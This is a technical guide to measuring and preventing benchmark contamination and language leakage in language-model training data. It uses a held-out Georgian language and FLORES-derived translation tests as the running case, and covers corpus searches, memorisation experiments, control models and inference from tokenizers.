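Multilingual embeddings did very well on this test, but half of its pairs were duplicates, whereas almost none are in a corpus. Comparing a billion documents with 14,000 questions gives 14 trillion pairs, so a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce 14 million false positives. A better method is to take the closest 100 documents for each question and have a language model judge those 1.4 million pairs.

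Spiesberger and colleagues checked such a judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, against human labels on programming problems. It recognised at least 96% of exact or equivalent duplicates and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the other pairs. At that rate, 1.4 million pairs would produce up to 77,000 false alarms, few enough for a developer to discard the flagged documents from a corpus of a billion. The judge missed up to 30% of looser matches. A question with more than 100 copies in the corpus would also need a second search after the first removal.

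The right similarity threshold varies between languages. *mR3* (2025) removed questions from MMMLU that were too similar to those in another test, INCLUDE, using a threshold of 0.7 chosen by inspecting Chinese questions. For some language pairs, such as Italian and Chinese, nothing reached 0.7, so it removed the 20 closest matches whether or not they were duplicates. It also included the answer options in the comparison, because a question like "which of the following is correct" could match almost anything.

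The alternative is to translate first and then search for shared runs of words. Translating the test takes little compute, but the leaked copy may use different words from the new translation. Translating the corpus into English has the same weakness. If the Arabic item is translated back as "Karim mends 3 nets daily. How many nets will he mend in 14 days?", the longest run it shares with the original is 11 tokens, from "in 14 days" to the end of the options, so a 13-token filter would still miss it. This approach seems to have no published error rates.

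Translating the training data is also slower than embedding it. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At roughly four bytes per token, embedding a trillion tokens would take a month on the same GPUs. Idahl and colleagues used two large translation models, the smaller of which produced about 1,000 tokens per second on each A100, an older GPU. At that speed, eight A100s would need about four years to translate a trillion tokens. Small dedicated translation models are several times faster, but still slower than embedding.

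For a Georgian test translated from English, an evaluator should first run an n-gram search for the English originals, which takes little compute and finds verbatim copies. A multilingual embedding search can then find reworded copies and copies in other languages. If the corpus includes machine-translated documents, it is best to search their sources too and remove each flagged document in every language. This is possible with MultiSynt/MT because every translation keeps its source document's identifier. Translation tests need a further check for memorized reference translations, since *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that about 10% of its translation test examples were already in the pretraining data. An evaluator who can't search the corpus can have Georgian speakers write new questions and keep them unpublished until testing is over.

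## Translation tests and their shared sources

A translation test, a topic-labelling test and a reading test of a model's Georgian can all use the same sentences. The sentences come from FLORES-200, a multi-way parallel test, meaning that each sentence exists in many languages. Training a model on any one of the three tests exposes it to text from the other two.

### From wiki pages to a family of tests

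According to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), the FLORES series began in 2019 with Wikipedia sentences for testing translation between English and two other languages, Nepali and Sinhala. In *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021), Goyal, Gao and colleagues built a much larger set. They took a few consecutive sentences from each of 842 English articles on Wikinews, Wikijunior (non-fiction for children) and Wikivoyage (a travel guide). Professionals translated the resulting 3,001 sentences into about a hundred languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes the set's extension to 204 languages, called FLORES-200.

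Anyone can download 2,009 of these sentences. The developers kept the other 992 on a server that scores submitted translations, but this hides only the translations. The English originals are on public wiki pages, and they are the reference answers when a model translates from Georgian into English.

Adelani, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the public FLORES-200 sentences into SIB-200, a topic-labelling test. They labelled the English versions, kept 1,004 sentences with a usable topic, and copied each label to the same sentence in 204 other languages. They pooled the public development and test portions of FLORES-200 before making their own split, so a developer who trains on the 701 training sentences of SIB-200 is almost certainly training on FLORES-200 test sentences as well.

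The reading test Belebele uses even more of the text. *The Belebele Benchmark* (Bandarkar, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes 900 multiple-choice questions about 488 passages taken from FLORES-200, in 122 language variants. The passages average 4.1 sentences each, or about 2,000 sentences in total, so they must include most of the 2,009 public sentences in FLORES-200. For Hindi, Urdu, Bengali, Nepali and Sinhala, annotators also produced romanized versions. A filter for Bengali script would remove the passages in that script but leave the romanized copies.

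Other sites redistribute the sentences. A Faroese download page, *FLORES-200* (2022), offers one file per language, with the sentences in the same order in each. A web crawler that collected these files would pick up every translation, but never next to its original.

Some developers have deliberately trained on FLORES-200. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, used it to fine-tune Bloomz, a multilingual model, on translation. For Twi and some other African languages, they had no other fine-tuning data. Bandarkar and colleagues report Bloomz's Belebele scores but exclude the model from their analysis because it was trained on FLORES-200. They also warn that Belebele itself may end up in pretraining corpora now that it is public.

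### Wikipedia, scripture and machine-translated pages

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, by a team mostly at Google, measured how much of FLORES-200 is in ordinary training data. The team searched public corpora for runs of eight tokens from the test items and extended each match as far as it would go. They counted an item as exposed if the longest match covered more than 70% of the original or of the translation. They found that 900 of 3,036 FLORES items (30%) were exposed, compared with 681 of 10,172 items (7%) from the 2023 test of WMT, a yearly translation conference.

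The 3,036 FLORES items are the same 1,012 English sentences paired with Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages that have little text online. The 900 matches are exactly three times 300, so the search probably found the same 300 English sentences for each language. It's unclear whether those sentences came from the original wiki pages or from copies of the test. Removing the held-out language would not have removed them in either case.

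For many rare languages, most translated text is religious. Goyal and colleagues mention the Bible and the magazines of Jehovah's Witnesses as common sources of parallel text for training. Tests use scripture too, and Adelani and colleagues note that Taxi1500, a classification test in 1,500 languages, is biased towards religious text. A corpus without a word of the held-out language will still contain the Bible in English, probably in several translations. A model that recognises a verse from a name and a number could recite the English version instead of translating.

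Web pages that exist in many languages are a less obvious shared source. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched sentences across 90 languages in web crawls from 2017 to 2020. They found 6.4 billion sentences with at least one translation, and 57.1% of these existed in three or more languages. On average, a translated sentence existed in four languages if it was in one of the ten languages with the most text, and in 8.6 if it was in one of the ten with the least.

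Most of the widely translated text seems to be machine translation. Sentences in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than those in two. When Thompson and colleagues looked up some of the widely translated sentences, most came from low-effort English articles that were probably written to earn advertising money, such as one giving six tips for new boat owners. Religious text made up 5.4% of the sentences in eight or more languages, compared with 3.4% of those in two.

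If a new test is built from web text, a Georgian sentence in it may be a machine translation of an English page that the model has read, in which case the model has already seen the answer. A model would also score higher for writing like a translation engine. Goyal and colleagues had the same problem when some of the professional translators they hired submitted the output of online translation engines despite instructions not to. Goyal and colleagues rejected translations that were suspiciously close to one engine's output.

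### Planting test items during pretraining

*Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* provides the most careful measurement of how such exposure affects translation scores. The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens of English, eight other languages and some parallel text. They removed exposed items from the tests so that the baseline model was uncontaminated. To avoid training every model from scratch, they continued training from saved copies of the baseline, with test items planted in the data that followed.

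For each model size they tried 42 combinations of format, timing and repetition. The model saw only the original sentences, only the translations, or each pair together in the format of the test. The planted items came 30%, 60% or 90% of the way through training, or were spread over the stretch from 30% to 90%, and each appeared 1, 10 or 100 times. These are some of the BLEU scores on the 2023 WMT test for the larger model, with 100 copies planted late in training:

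| Direction | Clean | Originals only | Translations only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 31.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 47.6 |
| English to Czech | 22.7 | 22.9 | 26.0 | 44.9 |
| English to Japanese | 5.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 9.9 |
| German to English | 33.6 | 33.5 | 35.7 | 47.6 |
| Hebrew to English | 38.6 | 36.7 | 39.9 | 59.9 |
| Chinese to English | 19.8 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 32.6 |

In this condition, seeing both sides together added 4.9 to 22.2 points across all 13 directions. The largest gain in any condition was about 30 points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one.

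A test item is also a good example of translation, so some of the gain could be real learning. The team checked this on the 2024 WMT test, which they had not planted in the training data. From English into German, the model's score rose by 16.6 points on the planted test but only 2.1 on the 2024 test, so nearly all of the gain was memorization.

The translations alone had little effect. They raised the score in 11 of the 13 directions, but only by 1.1 points on average. They also raised scores on the unplanted 2024 test by about 0.8 points in the six directions listed, so the gain looks more like slight general improvement, or chance variation between runs, than recall of the test. The originals alone changed the scores by −1.9 to +1.7 points.

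When both sides appeared together, repetition greatly increased the gain. For English into Czech, it rose from 3.0 points after one copy to 11.3 after ten and 22.2 after a hundred. When the team planted 100 copies early, the larger model's German-to-English score jumped to about 70 BLEU, then sank to about 40 over the next 100,000 training steps. Copies spread throughout training generally left the highest scores at the end. This is a problem for developers because ordinary shuffling spreads duplicates in the same way.

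The team also planted originals and their translations as separate documents, which is how the Faroese files might appear in a corpus. A single copy planted this way late in training inflated scores more than translations alone did, but less than complete pairs. The effect was stronger when both documents were in the same batch, the group of texts a model processes in one training step. So even unpaired copies of a multi-way test carry some risk.

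Planting the test had no measurable effect for Achinese, Wolof and Yoruba, languages in which the corpus had no intentional text. With 100 copies of the complete pairs, the larger model's score for translation into English went from 0.1 to 0.7 for Achinese, from 1.5 to 1.8 for Wolof, and from 1.4 to 1.3 for Yoruba. The model handled English very well, and its training data included the English answers next to the questions, but it apparently could not use the questions to retrieve them.

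This result suggests that a few leaked test items won't help a model that has learned none of the language, which is encouraging for someone who holds out Georgian. But the models in this experiment had to translate without help, and a dictionary in the prompt might be enough to trigger recall of the leaked items. The team also trained only one model for each condition, and none had more than 8 billion parameters.

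### Bloomz and Llama

In *When Flores Bloomz Wrong*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter version of Bloomz, whose developers had trained it on the FLORES translation test, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reported training on FLORES. Both models translated 997 FLORES sentences in all 210 directions between 15 languages.

Bloomz scored between 40 and 90 BLEU when translating into eight of the languages, including English, Tamil and Chinese. Two competent human translators would rarely agree that closely. Llama reached only 30 to 40 BLEU, and only in a few directions. To rule out that Bloomz was simply very good at some of these languages, Tan and colleagues gave it two other collections of translated text, with these results:

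| Direction | FLORES-200 | PMIndia | Mann-ki-Baat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Malayalam | 75.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| English to Odia | 69.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| English to Tamil | 87.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The scores on the other two collections are so low that Bloomz may have failed to follow the prompt or answered in the wrong language. They therefore don't prove that it had no ability in Tamil. But only memorization seems to explain a score of 87.6 on one test and less than 1 on the others.

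The target language affected Bloomz's scores far more than the source language did. Bloomz scored near zero when translating into Bambara, Fon or Kikuyu, but got middling scores when translating from them. Although it had not been trained on Ewe or Maori, it scored above 10 BLEU when translating from them into a few languages, beating Llama. Tan and colleagues conclude that Bloomz had memorized the answers in certain target languages and could retrieve them from many source languages.

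To find out what triggers this recall, they reworded the source sentences. They had Llama translate FLORES sentences from Portuguese into other languages, then had Bloomz translate the results into Tamil. They also had Llama paraphrase the original sentences. The Vietnamese paraphrases were much closer to the original wording than the retranslations were (62.6 BLEU compared with 30.8), but Bloomz scored only 62.2 on the paraphrases and 79.4 on the retranslations, so recall doesn't depend on the exact wording.

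Some of the retranslated sentences were close to nonsense but still produced BLEU scores of 20 to 60. Tan and colleagues read such failed retranslations and found that many still contained the original names and numbers. In one Malayalam sentence about an ice hockey player's sixtieth goal of the season, almost nothing survived except the number 60 and the word for "season".

### Replacing the names

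To test for memorization, Tan and colleagues took about 640 sentences containing names, dates or numbers and replaced one or all of these details. For example, they changed a Brazilian footballer to an Argentine one, or 53 matches to 78. They then compared the models' translations of the altered sentences with the original reference translations.

Bloomz lost 5 to 10 points when one detail in the source text was changed and 10 to 20 when every detail was. Llama lost about 5 and about 10 points under the same changes. Most of the drop comes from the outdated references rather than from memorization, because a model that correctly writes "Argentine" loses points against a reference that still has "Brazilian". A drop alone is therefore weak evidence of contamination, and an evaluator who uses the original references needs an uncontaminated model for comparison.

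*Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), a later project that shares three researchers with this study, removed the problem by changing the references too. The team rewrote 200 FLORES sentences for each of 27 combinations of language and place, such as German for Switzerland. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 drafted each new sentence and its English translation, keeping the structure but changing the names, and a person who had lived in the place checked both. With matching references, Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.4 points higher on the new sentences than on the originals. This supports the view that most of its earlier loss came from the outdated references, though the two projects used different sentences and replacements.

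Scores for most of the 32 models that Chen and colleagues tested changed by less than about 2 BLEU, but Aya Expanse 8B fell by 8.9 points and the translation model Seed-X-PPO-7B by 9.7. Chen and colleagues then counted how often words that occurred only in the original reference appeared in translations of the new sentence. The rate was 1.0% for Aya and 1.2% for Seed-X, compared with an average of 0.9% across models, so there is no direct evidence that either had memorized the text.

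The two models may instead have adapted to the style of FLORES. A Chinese speaker checked translations of sentences set in China and found 21 errors each from Seed-X and Qwen3.5-9B, but Seed-X scored 41.9 BLEU and Qwen 37.3. A model that has learned how FLORES translators phrase things could score higher in this way without having memorized any particular sentence.

New names can also make a sentence harder in itself. The models lost 4.3 points on average when Chinese sentences were moved to Singapore, and gained 0.9 when the sentences were moved to the United States. A model's drop is therefore informative only when compared with other models' results on the same sentences. Chen and colleagues did not include Bloomz, so it is still unknown how well this version of the probe detects a model that certainly trained on the test.

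### Do memorized translations matter?

One study found that exposure to only the translations hardly affects a model's score, while the other attributes high scores to memorized translations. The two findings are compatible because the models learned the translations in different ways.

Suppose the test asks for an English translation of the Bengali sentence about the fisherman. In the pretraining experiment, a model that saw "only the translation" was trained on "The fisherman repaired three nets before the rain" as a standalone document, so nothing in particular trained it to produce that sentence in answer to a request. For Bloomz, Sutawika and colleagues gave the model a sentence with an instruction to translate it, and trained it to predict only the translation. If Bloomz learned the English sentence as the answer to a French one, the Bengali sentence could bring up the same answer,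 because multilingual models represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways.

Target-side memorization, as Tan and colleagues call it, is therefore closer to seeing both sides of a pair together, but with a different source language. The pretraining experiment doesn't seem to have included this case. It tested the same pairs it planted, but did not plant French–English pairs and then test translation from German into English.

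Tan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama on FLORES sentences in 11 languages, with English as the source or the target. The 90 directions between the other ten languages were left out of the fine-tuning. Scores rose in most of these, by up to 16 BLEU, but mostly fell for translations into Vietnamese and Swahili.

The gains were largest for translation into English, possibly because the English answers were repeated more often. In each pass through the data, an English sentence was the answer to ten different source sentences, while a Tamil sentence was the answer only to its English version.

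The experiment had no control model trained on the same amount of other translated text, so some of the gain could have come from practice at translating. But COMET, an automatic measure of how well a translation preserves meaning, fell in every direction except those into Maori and Xhosa. If the model had become a better translator, COMET should have risen with BLEU. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model recited some sentences perfectly and translated the rest worse than before.

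The amount of exposure also differed. In the pretraining experiment, test items made up less than 5% of any batch, and even those seen late in training were followed by about 30 billion tokens of other text, during which the model could forget them. Tan and colleagues trained only on the test, in three passes, until the model had memorized much of it. Their result shows that memorized answers can carry over to new translation directions, but it probably overstates this effect for accidental exposure in pretraining. It is a better guide to what happens when a test gets into instruction data.

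The results for unfamiliar languages are harder to reconcile. Planted pairs had no effect for Yoruba, but Bloomz scored above 10 BLEU from Ewe and Maori. One possible reason is that Bloomz had learned each answer from many source languages, so it needed only a few clues to recall it. Ewe and Maori use the Latin alphabet, so many names look the same as in English or French. Bloomz had also trained on Fon, which is closely related to Ewe.

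Bloomz's failures fit the pretraining result better. Its fine-tuning data included Bambara, but it could not produce the Bambara answers. A model may need to know a language to some degree before it can memorize sentences in it.

Georgian would give a model fewer clues than Maori, since only the numbers look familiar. Romanizing the test would make the names recognizable too, and a word list would add more clues. Tests that measure learning from a prompt often include romanized text or word lists, so it is especially important to keep their English side out of the training data.

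### Choosing and checking a translation test

An evaluator should trace each test sentence to its origin before filtering the corpus. Goyal and colleagues recorded the web address of every FLORES sentence, so a developer can remove the source pages by address and by text. The search should also cover every test built on the same sentences. In the web corpus that Idahl and colleagues searched, about ten times as many documents matched Belebele as matched FLORES-200, so searching for FLORES-200 alone could have missed most of the contaminated documents. The evaluator should also search instruction data, where a few sentences paired with their translations can do more damage than English sentences alone in pretraining.

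A score in one direction can't show the pattern that revealed contamination in Bloomz. The evaluator should test the held-out language in both directions with every other language the model supports, and also test translation between those other languages. If scores into English are high from every source language, including some the model handles poorly, it has probably memorized the English side of the test. A second test from an unrelated source helps confirm this, as PMIndia did for Tamil. A model that hasn't memorized the first test should do roughly as well on both, allowing for differences in difficulty.

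Newly written text is safer than any public test, but a recent date doesn't guarantee that the text is new. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* removed 162 items from the 2024 WMT test because the originals largely matched text in the paper's older corpora. The original language also matters, because if writers start in English or adapt an English article, the reference may already be online. BOUQuET, a 2025 translation test that Chen and colleagues describe, starts from original texts in eight languages. For Georgian, the evaluator can have native speakers write about local subjects in Georgian and then commission an English translation, so that the reference did not exist before the test. The evaluator also needs to check the translations for copied engine output, as Goyal and colleagues did, preferably with an engine that runs offline, because pasting unpublished sentences into an online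 service could leak the test.

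## Checking that the exclusion worked

An evaluator who has filtered Georgian out of a corpus still has to find out how much remains. Checking the corpus first is best, because fixing a leak before training takes only another round of filtering. Tests on the trained model can then catch some of what the corpus checks missed.

### Counting, sampling and searching the corpus

A program can count the Georgian letters in every remaining document. The count should be zero, apart from known exceptions such as emoticons. The program should run on the final training files, because earlier steps may have decoded or added text, and it should report any data it could not read. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) describes a search of the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, for sentences from a new dataset. The search program logged how many lines it read and how many caused errors, so that unreadable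 data would not be mistaken for clean data.

No exact count is possible for romanized Georgian, or for French in an English corpus, so people have to read samples. If a share p of the documents contains the language, the chance that n random documents include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 random documents contain no romanized Georgian, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all documents do. In a corpus of a billion documents, that still allows a million documents. At 500 tokens each, they could contain 500 million tokens of Georgian. To lower the limit to a million tokens, someone would have to read 1.5 million documents and find nothing.

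The rule also assumes that readers recognise every case. If they miss one in five, 3,000 documents count as only 2,400, and the limit rises to 0.125%.

A classifier can check a much larger sample. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2 that uses two tables. One lists every document's web address, language scores and other details without its text, which allows exact counts. The other contains the text of about two million documents, one in every 13. If a sample like this is effectively random and contains no leaks, the whole corpus probably contains fewer than about 40 leaked documents (3 × 13). This estimate covers only the kinds of leak that the classifier can recognise.

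Searching for likely leaks is more efficient than random sampling. If 1,000 Georgian phrasebook pages remain among a billion documents, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including even one. A search for *gamarjoba* ("hello") finds every page that spells the word that way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index for such searches over 46 terabytes of web text. Building it took 50 days on one large server, and it takes up less than half as much space as the text. Counting a short string takes under half a second. For Georgian, useful searches would include:

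- common words and phrases in several romanized spellings, such as *madloba* ("thank you") and *rogora khar* ("how are you")
- web addresses that end in .ge, Georgia's domain, or contain the language code "ka", and the addresses of known phrasebooks and grammars
- signs of a bilingual page, such as "in Georgian" before a quotation, or the label "Kartuli:", the language's own name for itself.

The index finds only exact matches, so every spelling needs its own query. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for very large corpora that allows looser matches, which might reduce the number of queries needed.

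The evaluator also needs to know how many pages the searches miss. Suppose a search for words finds 400 Georgian pages, a search for addresses finds 300, and 200 pages are in both sets. The word search finds two thirds of the pages that the address search finds. If the searches are independent, it probably finds two thirds of all the Georgian pages, so there are about 600. Together the searches find 500, so they miss about 100. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because pages that are easy to find in one way are often easy to find in another.

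To test the filter itself, a developer can add 1,000 labelled pages of romanized Georgian to the corpus before filtering, count how many survive, and then delete the survivors. If none survive, the rule of three puts the filter's miss rate for pages like these below 0.3%, with about 95% confidence.

### Testing the model before it learns the language

An evaluator who plans to teach a model Georgian should test its Georgian first, because teaching hides earlier differences between models. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer used models' existing representations to label parts of speech in other languages, RoBERTa, an English model, was 12.5 points less accurate than a multilingual one. Fine-tuning both models on the task narrowed the gap to 2.65 points. *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models trained on different mixtures of English, Dutch and Chinese. A language's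 share of the training data explained about half of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 14% to 37% afterwards.

**Minimal pairs** test grammar. A model that guesses on 1,000 pairs will score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, and on 100 pairs between 40% and 60%. A higher score is unlikely to be chance, but it may not come from a leak. Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, trained small models on English dialogues written by other language models, which presumably contained almost no Spanish or Chinese. The English-only models still did better than expected on Spanish minimal pairs, because sentence length partly predicted the answer. They also did better than expected at judging whether Chinese words have similar meanings, because related words often share a character, as 电话 ("telephone") and 电视 ("television") do. Names, numbers and punctuation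 can give similar help. Minimal pairs can also miss a leak, since a model whose only training text in the language was a phrasebook may know many words but little grammar.

**Prediction loss** measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text in the language. For comparing models with different tokenizers, the best unit is bits per character:

−log₂ p(text) / number of characters.

A model that guessed at random among Georgian's 33 letters, with equal odds for each, would have a loss of about 5 bits per letter. In Blevins and Zettlemoyer's tests on non-English text, BERT's loss was 2.51 bits per character higher than that of multilingual models. RoBERTa's was only 0.87 higher, and its training data contained far more stray non-English text. A test in Georgian script could miss a leak of romanized Georgian, so the evaluator should measure the loss in both scripts. The test passages should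 be short, because a model picks up letter patterns from the start of a passage and predicts the rest better, even in a language that was absent from its training data.

**Word translation** tests detect leaks from dictionaries and phrasebooks. A multiple-choice test with four English options, where random guessing scores 25%, detects fainter knowledge than asking the model to write the translation. The word list should leave out names and loanwords such as *telefoni*, which a model can guess from English.

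**Free generation** can show what sort of text leaked. After Dango's instruction training, Matta and colleagues asked it to translate a Japanese sentence about staying calm under pressure into English. The answer was mostly nonsense but included "I love you" and "you are not". They think these fragments come from the short phrases their filter allowed. But a model can usually recognise more than it can write, so a failure to produce the excluded language is weak evidence that none leaked.

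### Control models

A chance-level score is weak evidence that the exclusion worked unless the evaluator knows that the test can detect knowledge of the language. To check this, the evaluator can train an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered corpus and give it the same test. If that model also scores 50% on the Georgian pairs, the test may be too hard, or the unfiltered corpus may have contained too little Georgian to affect the score.

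Because filtering removes text, the evaluator has to choose what to keep equal between the filtered and unfiltered models. If both train for the same time, the filtered model trains on more of the remaining text, and keeping that amount equal means training the unfiltered model for longer. *Double Trouble* (2026) makes both comparisons. It compares a bilingual model trained for 1,500 steps in English and 1,500 in another language with English-only models trained for 1,500 and 3,000 steps. The tokenizer should match as well. *Bilingual Language Models Capture Cross-Linguistic Influence in Second-Language Reading* (2026) describes training a separate English-only model for each of 11 language pairs so that it could use the same tokenizer as the bilingual models.

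A twin can also measure the effect of leaked test questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing every training document that shared a run of 13 words with a test, which was about 800,000 documents, or 0.13% of the corpus. The researchers retrained their models on the rest and compared the results.

A second excluded language helps separate knowledge of Georgian from skill at the test. Armenian would be a good choice because it has its own alphabet. The developer filters it out in the same way but never teaches it to the model. If the model's Armenian score rises after lessons in Georgian, part of the gain in Georgian probably comes from practice with that kind of question. Before the lessons, a higher score in Georgian than in Armenian may mean that Georgian text leaked into the training data, or just that the Georgian test is easier. The comparison won't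 reveal a fault in the filter that lets both languages through equally.

A model that has never seen Georgian can still score above chance by using accidental clues, such as sentence length. To check for this, the evaluator makes an enciphered copy of the test, consistently replacing each Georgian letter with another and leaving names, numbers and punctuation alone. The copy keeps the accidental clues, but its words no longer match anything the model has read. If the model scores 56% on both versions, the six points above chance come from such clues. If it scores 56% on the original and 50% on the copy, it has probably seen some Georgian. The usual objection is that a cipher breaks words into more tokens, but this hardly applies if the tokenizer already splits every Georgian letter into bytes.

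In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that a disguise like this blocks prior knowledge. They trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each used its own set of tokens. Training on invented facts in one copy did not help the models answer questions about them in the other, even at 7 billion parameters. A more capable model might still work out a simple letter cipher from a long passage.

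### Turning a score into an amount of exposure

If a model scores slightly above chance, a dose series can give a rough estimate of how much text in the excluded language could have caused that score. The evaluator trains several copies of the model, each with a different known amount of the language added to its training data, and finds which amount produces the same score.

Doses of ordinary Georgian would come on top of whatever had already leaked, so the series would have no true zero. Using enciphered Georgian for both the doses and the test avoids this, because none of it can have leaked. Here is an invented example with 1,000 minimal pairs:

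| Enciphered Georgian in training | Score on enciphered pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10,000 tokens | 51% |
| 100,000 tokens | 54% |
| 1 million tokens | 62% |
| 10 million tokens | 75% |

If the filtered model scores 54% on the ordinary Georgian pairs, it does about as well as a model trained on 100,000 tokens of Georgian. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about three points, so the estimate ranges from roughly 10,000 to 240,000 tokens.

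Nobody seems to have published such a series at doses this small. Zeng, Feng and Frank varied the share of Spanish or Chinese in a 100-million-word corpus from 10% to 90%. Even the smaller amounts led to fairly high scores, so their lowest dose was far too large for measuring a leak.

Gaber and colleagues did use small doses, but of facts. They invented 2,048 facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and aimed for the model to meet each one 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. With no exposure, models scored about what guessing would give. The researchers then fitted the equation

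accuracy in A = α + β_A × (exposures in A) + β_B × (exposures in B),

where β_B / β_A is the value of reading a fact in language B relative to reading it in A. For English and Arabic, the average over both directions was 0.9% in a small model, so 1,000 exposures in one language were worth about nine in the other. At 7 billion parameters, the value was 5.9%. The same method could express leaked Georgian as an equivalent amount of clean text. They inserted the facts at random, so the real number of exposures could differ from the target, and it is better to record how many the model actually met.

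The estimate is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Models learn more per token from a dictionary page than from a news report, so the doses should resemble the suspected leak. Larger models also seem to learn more from sparse foreign text, so a series from a small model may overstate how much of it was in a large model's training data. *Beetle* (2026) describes a training framework that controls the amount and timing of second-language text, which would make such experiments easier to set up.

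### When the training data are closed

Outsiders can't count, sample or search a company's private corpus, so they can examine only the developer's documentation, the tokenizer if it is public, and the model's behaviour.

A tokenizer contains clues because its makers build it from text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, repeatedly joins the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens and records the order of these merges. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use that order to work out the proportions of languages in the text. Suppose that in a sample of English, *t* + *h* occurs 30 times and *c* + *h* 10 times, while in a French sample of the same size the counts are 5 and 15. If the tokenizer merged *t* + *h* first, the share of English, a, must satisfy

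30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 10a + 15(1 − a),

which means that a is at least one third. Thousands of merges together narrow the range, and because the samples are never exact, the program looks for the shares that break the inequalities least.

In tests with 112 languages in known proportions, the method's typical error was about 0.014 percentage points. It estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer data was 99.1% English and that GPT-4o's was 39% non-English, with 68 languages each making up at least 0.1%.

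However, these small errors depend on having samples that resemble the hidden text. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers built from web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points. An error of that size would hide a share as small as Bengali's in PaLM's corpus.

Tokenizer data may also differ from the model's training data. Nearly half of the text used to train Meta's additions to Llama 3's tokenizer appears to be non-English, although Meta reported only that non-English text made up more than 5% of the model's training data. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can run without its merge order, so developers could also withhold that order.

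More recent methods need only the vocabulary. Tokens with low ID numbers are usually frequent. In *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to estimate how often each token occurred. They checked the method on SmolLM, whose training data are public, and its estimates for single tokens were off by about 6% of the true value on average. They could not check it on closed models.

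A token for a word doesn't prove that the model learned the word. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that almost half of the longer Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary came from sources such as pornography and gambling sites. GPT-4o could explain only 44% of these tokens, compared with 88% of normal ones. Similarly, a long Georgian token shows that the tokenizer's makers used Georgian text, but the lack of one shows only that Georgian was rare.

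Researchers can also estimate the mix of a model's training data from the text it generates. In *LLMSurgeon*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) sample text from a model with neutral prompts, sort it by source with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known confusions. This works well for large shares. For OLMo 3, they estimated 75.4% web text, and the true figure was 76.9%. But they estimated 8.31% Wikipedia when the true figure was 0.04%, so the method can't reliably detect a trace of a language such as Georgian. They have not tested it on multilingual corpora, and instruction training can distort what a model writes.

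Direct tests of the model are better for that purpose, although many commercial services don't provide the sentence probabilities that minimal pairs and prediction loss require. Evaluators can still use word translation, free generation, or a comparison of scores on an ordinary and an enciphered test. Changing the names in test sentences, or the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, can reveal that the model memorized the test. All these checks can show that a model has seen the language or the test. An evaluator who finds no such evidence can say that the model showed no measurable knowledge of Georgian, but not that the training data contained no Georgian.

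### What to report

A reader who wants to judge an exclusion needs the following information:

- the language, the scripts, the kinds of exposure and the training stages that the claim covers
- the filtering code, the thresholds as run, and the versions of the Unicode data and language classifiers
- how much text the filter removed from each source, and whether it also ran on instruction data and synthetic text
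- the exact script count after filtering, and any files the program could not read
- the size of each random sample, how the evaluator drew it, who or what checked it, and the resulting limit in tokens
- the search terms, the number of hits, and an estimate of what the searches missed
- scores from before any teaching, with the chance level, the margin of error and the results of the control models
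- the tokenizer's origin, and the sources of the test.

The evidence should match the claim. These examples start with the one that needs the least:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "The model showed no measurable knowledge of Georgian before we taught it." | Tests of grammar and vocabulary in both scripts, an enciphered copy of each test, and another model that passes the ordinary versions |
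| "The training data contain no Georgian letters and probably fewer than 100,000 tokens of romanized Georgian." | Access to the data from every training stage, an exact script count, targeted searches with an estimate of what they missed, and planted documents |
| "Earlier exposure accounts for at most two points of the model's final Georgian score." | All of the above, searches for translations and test text, and a dose series in which every model gets the same lessons and final test, with several training runs per dose |
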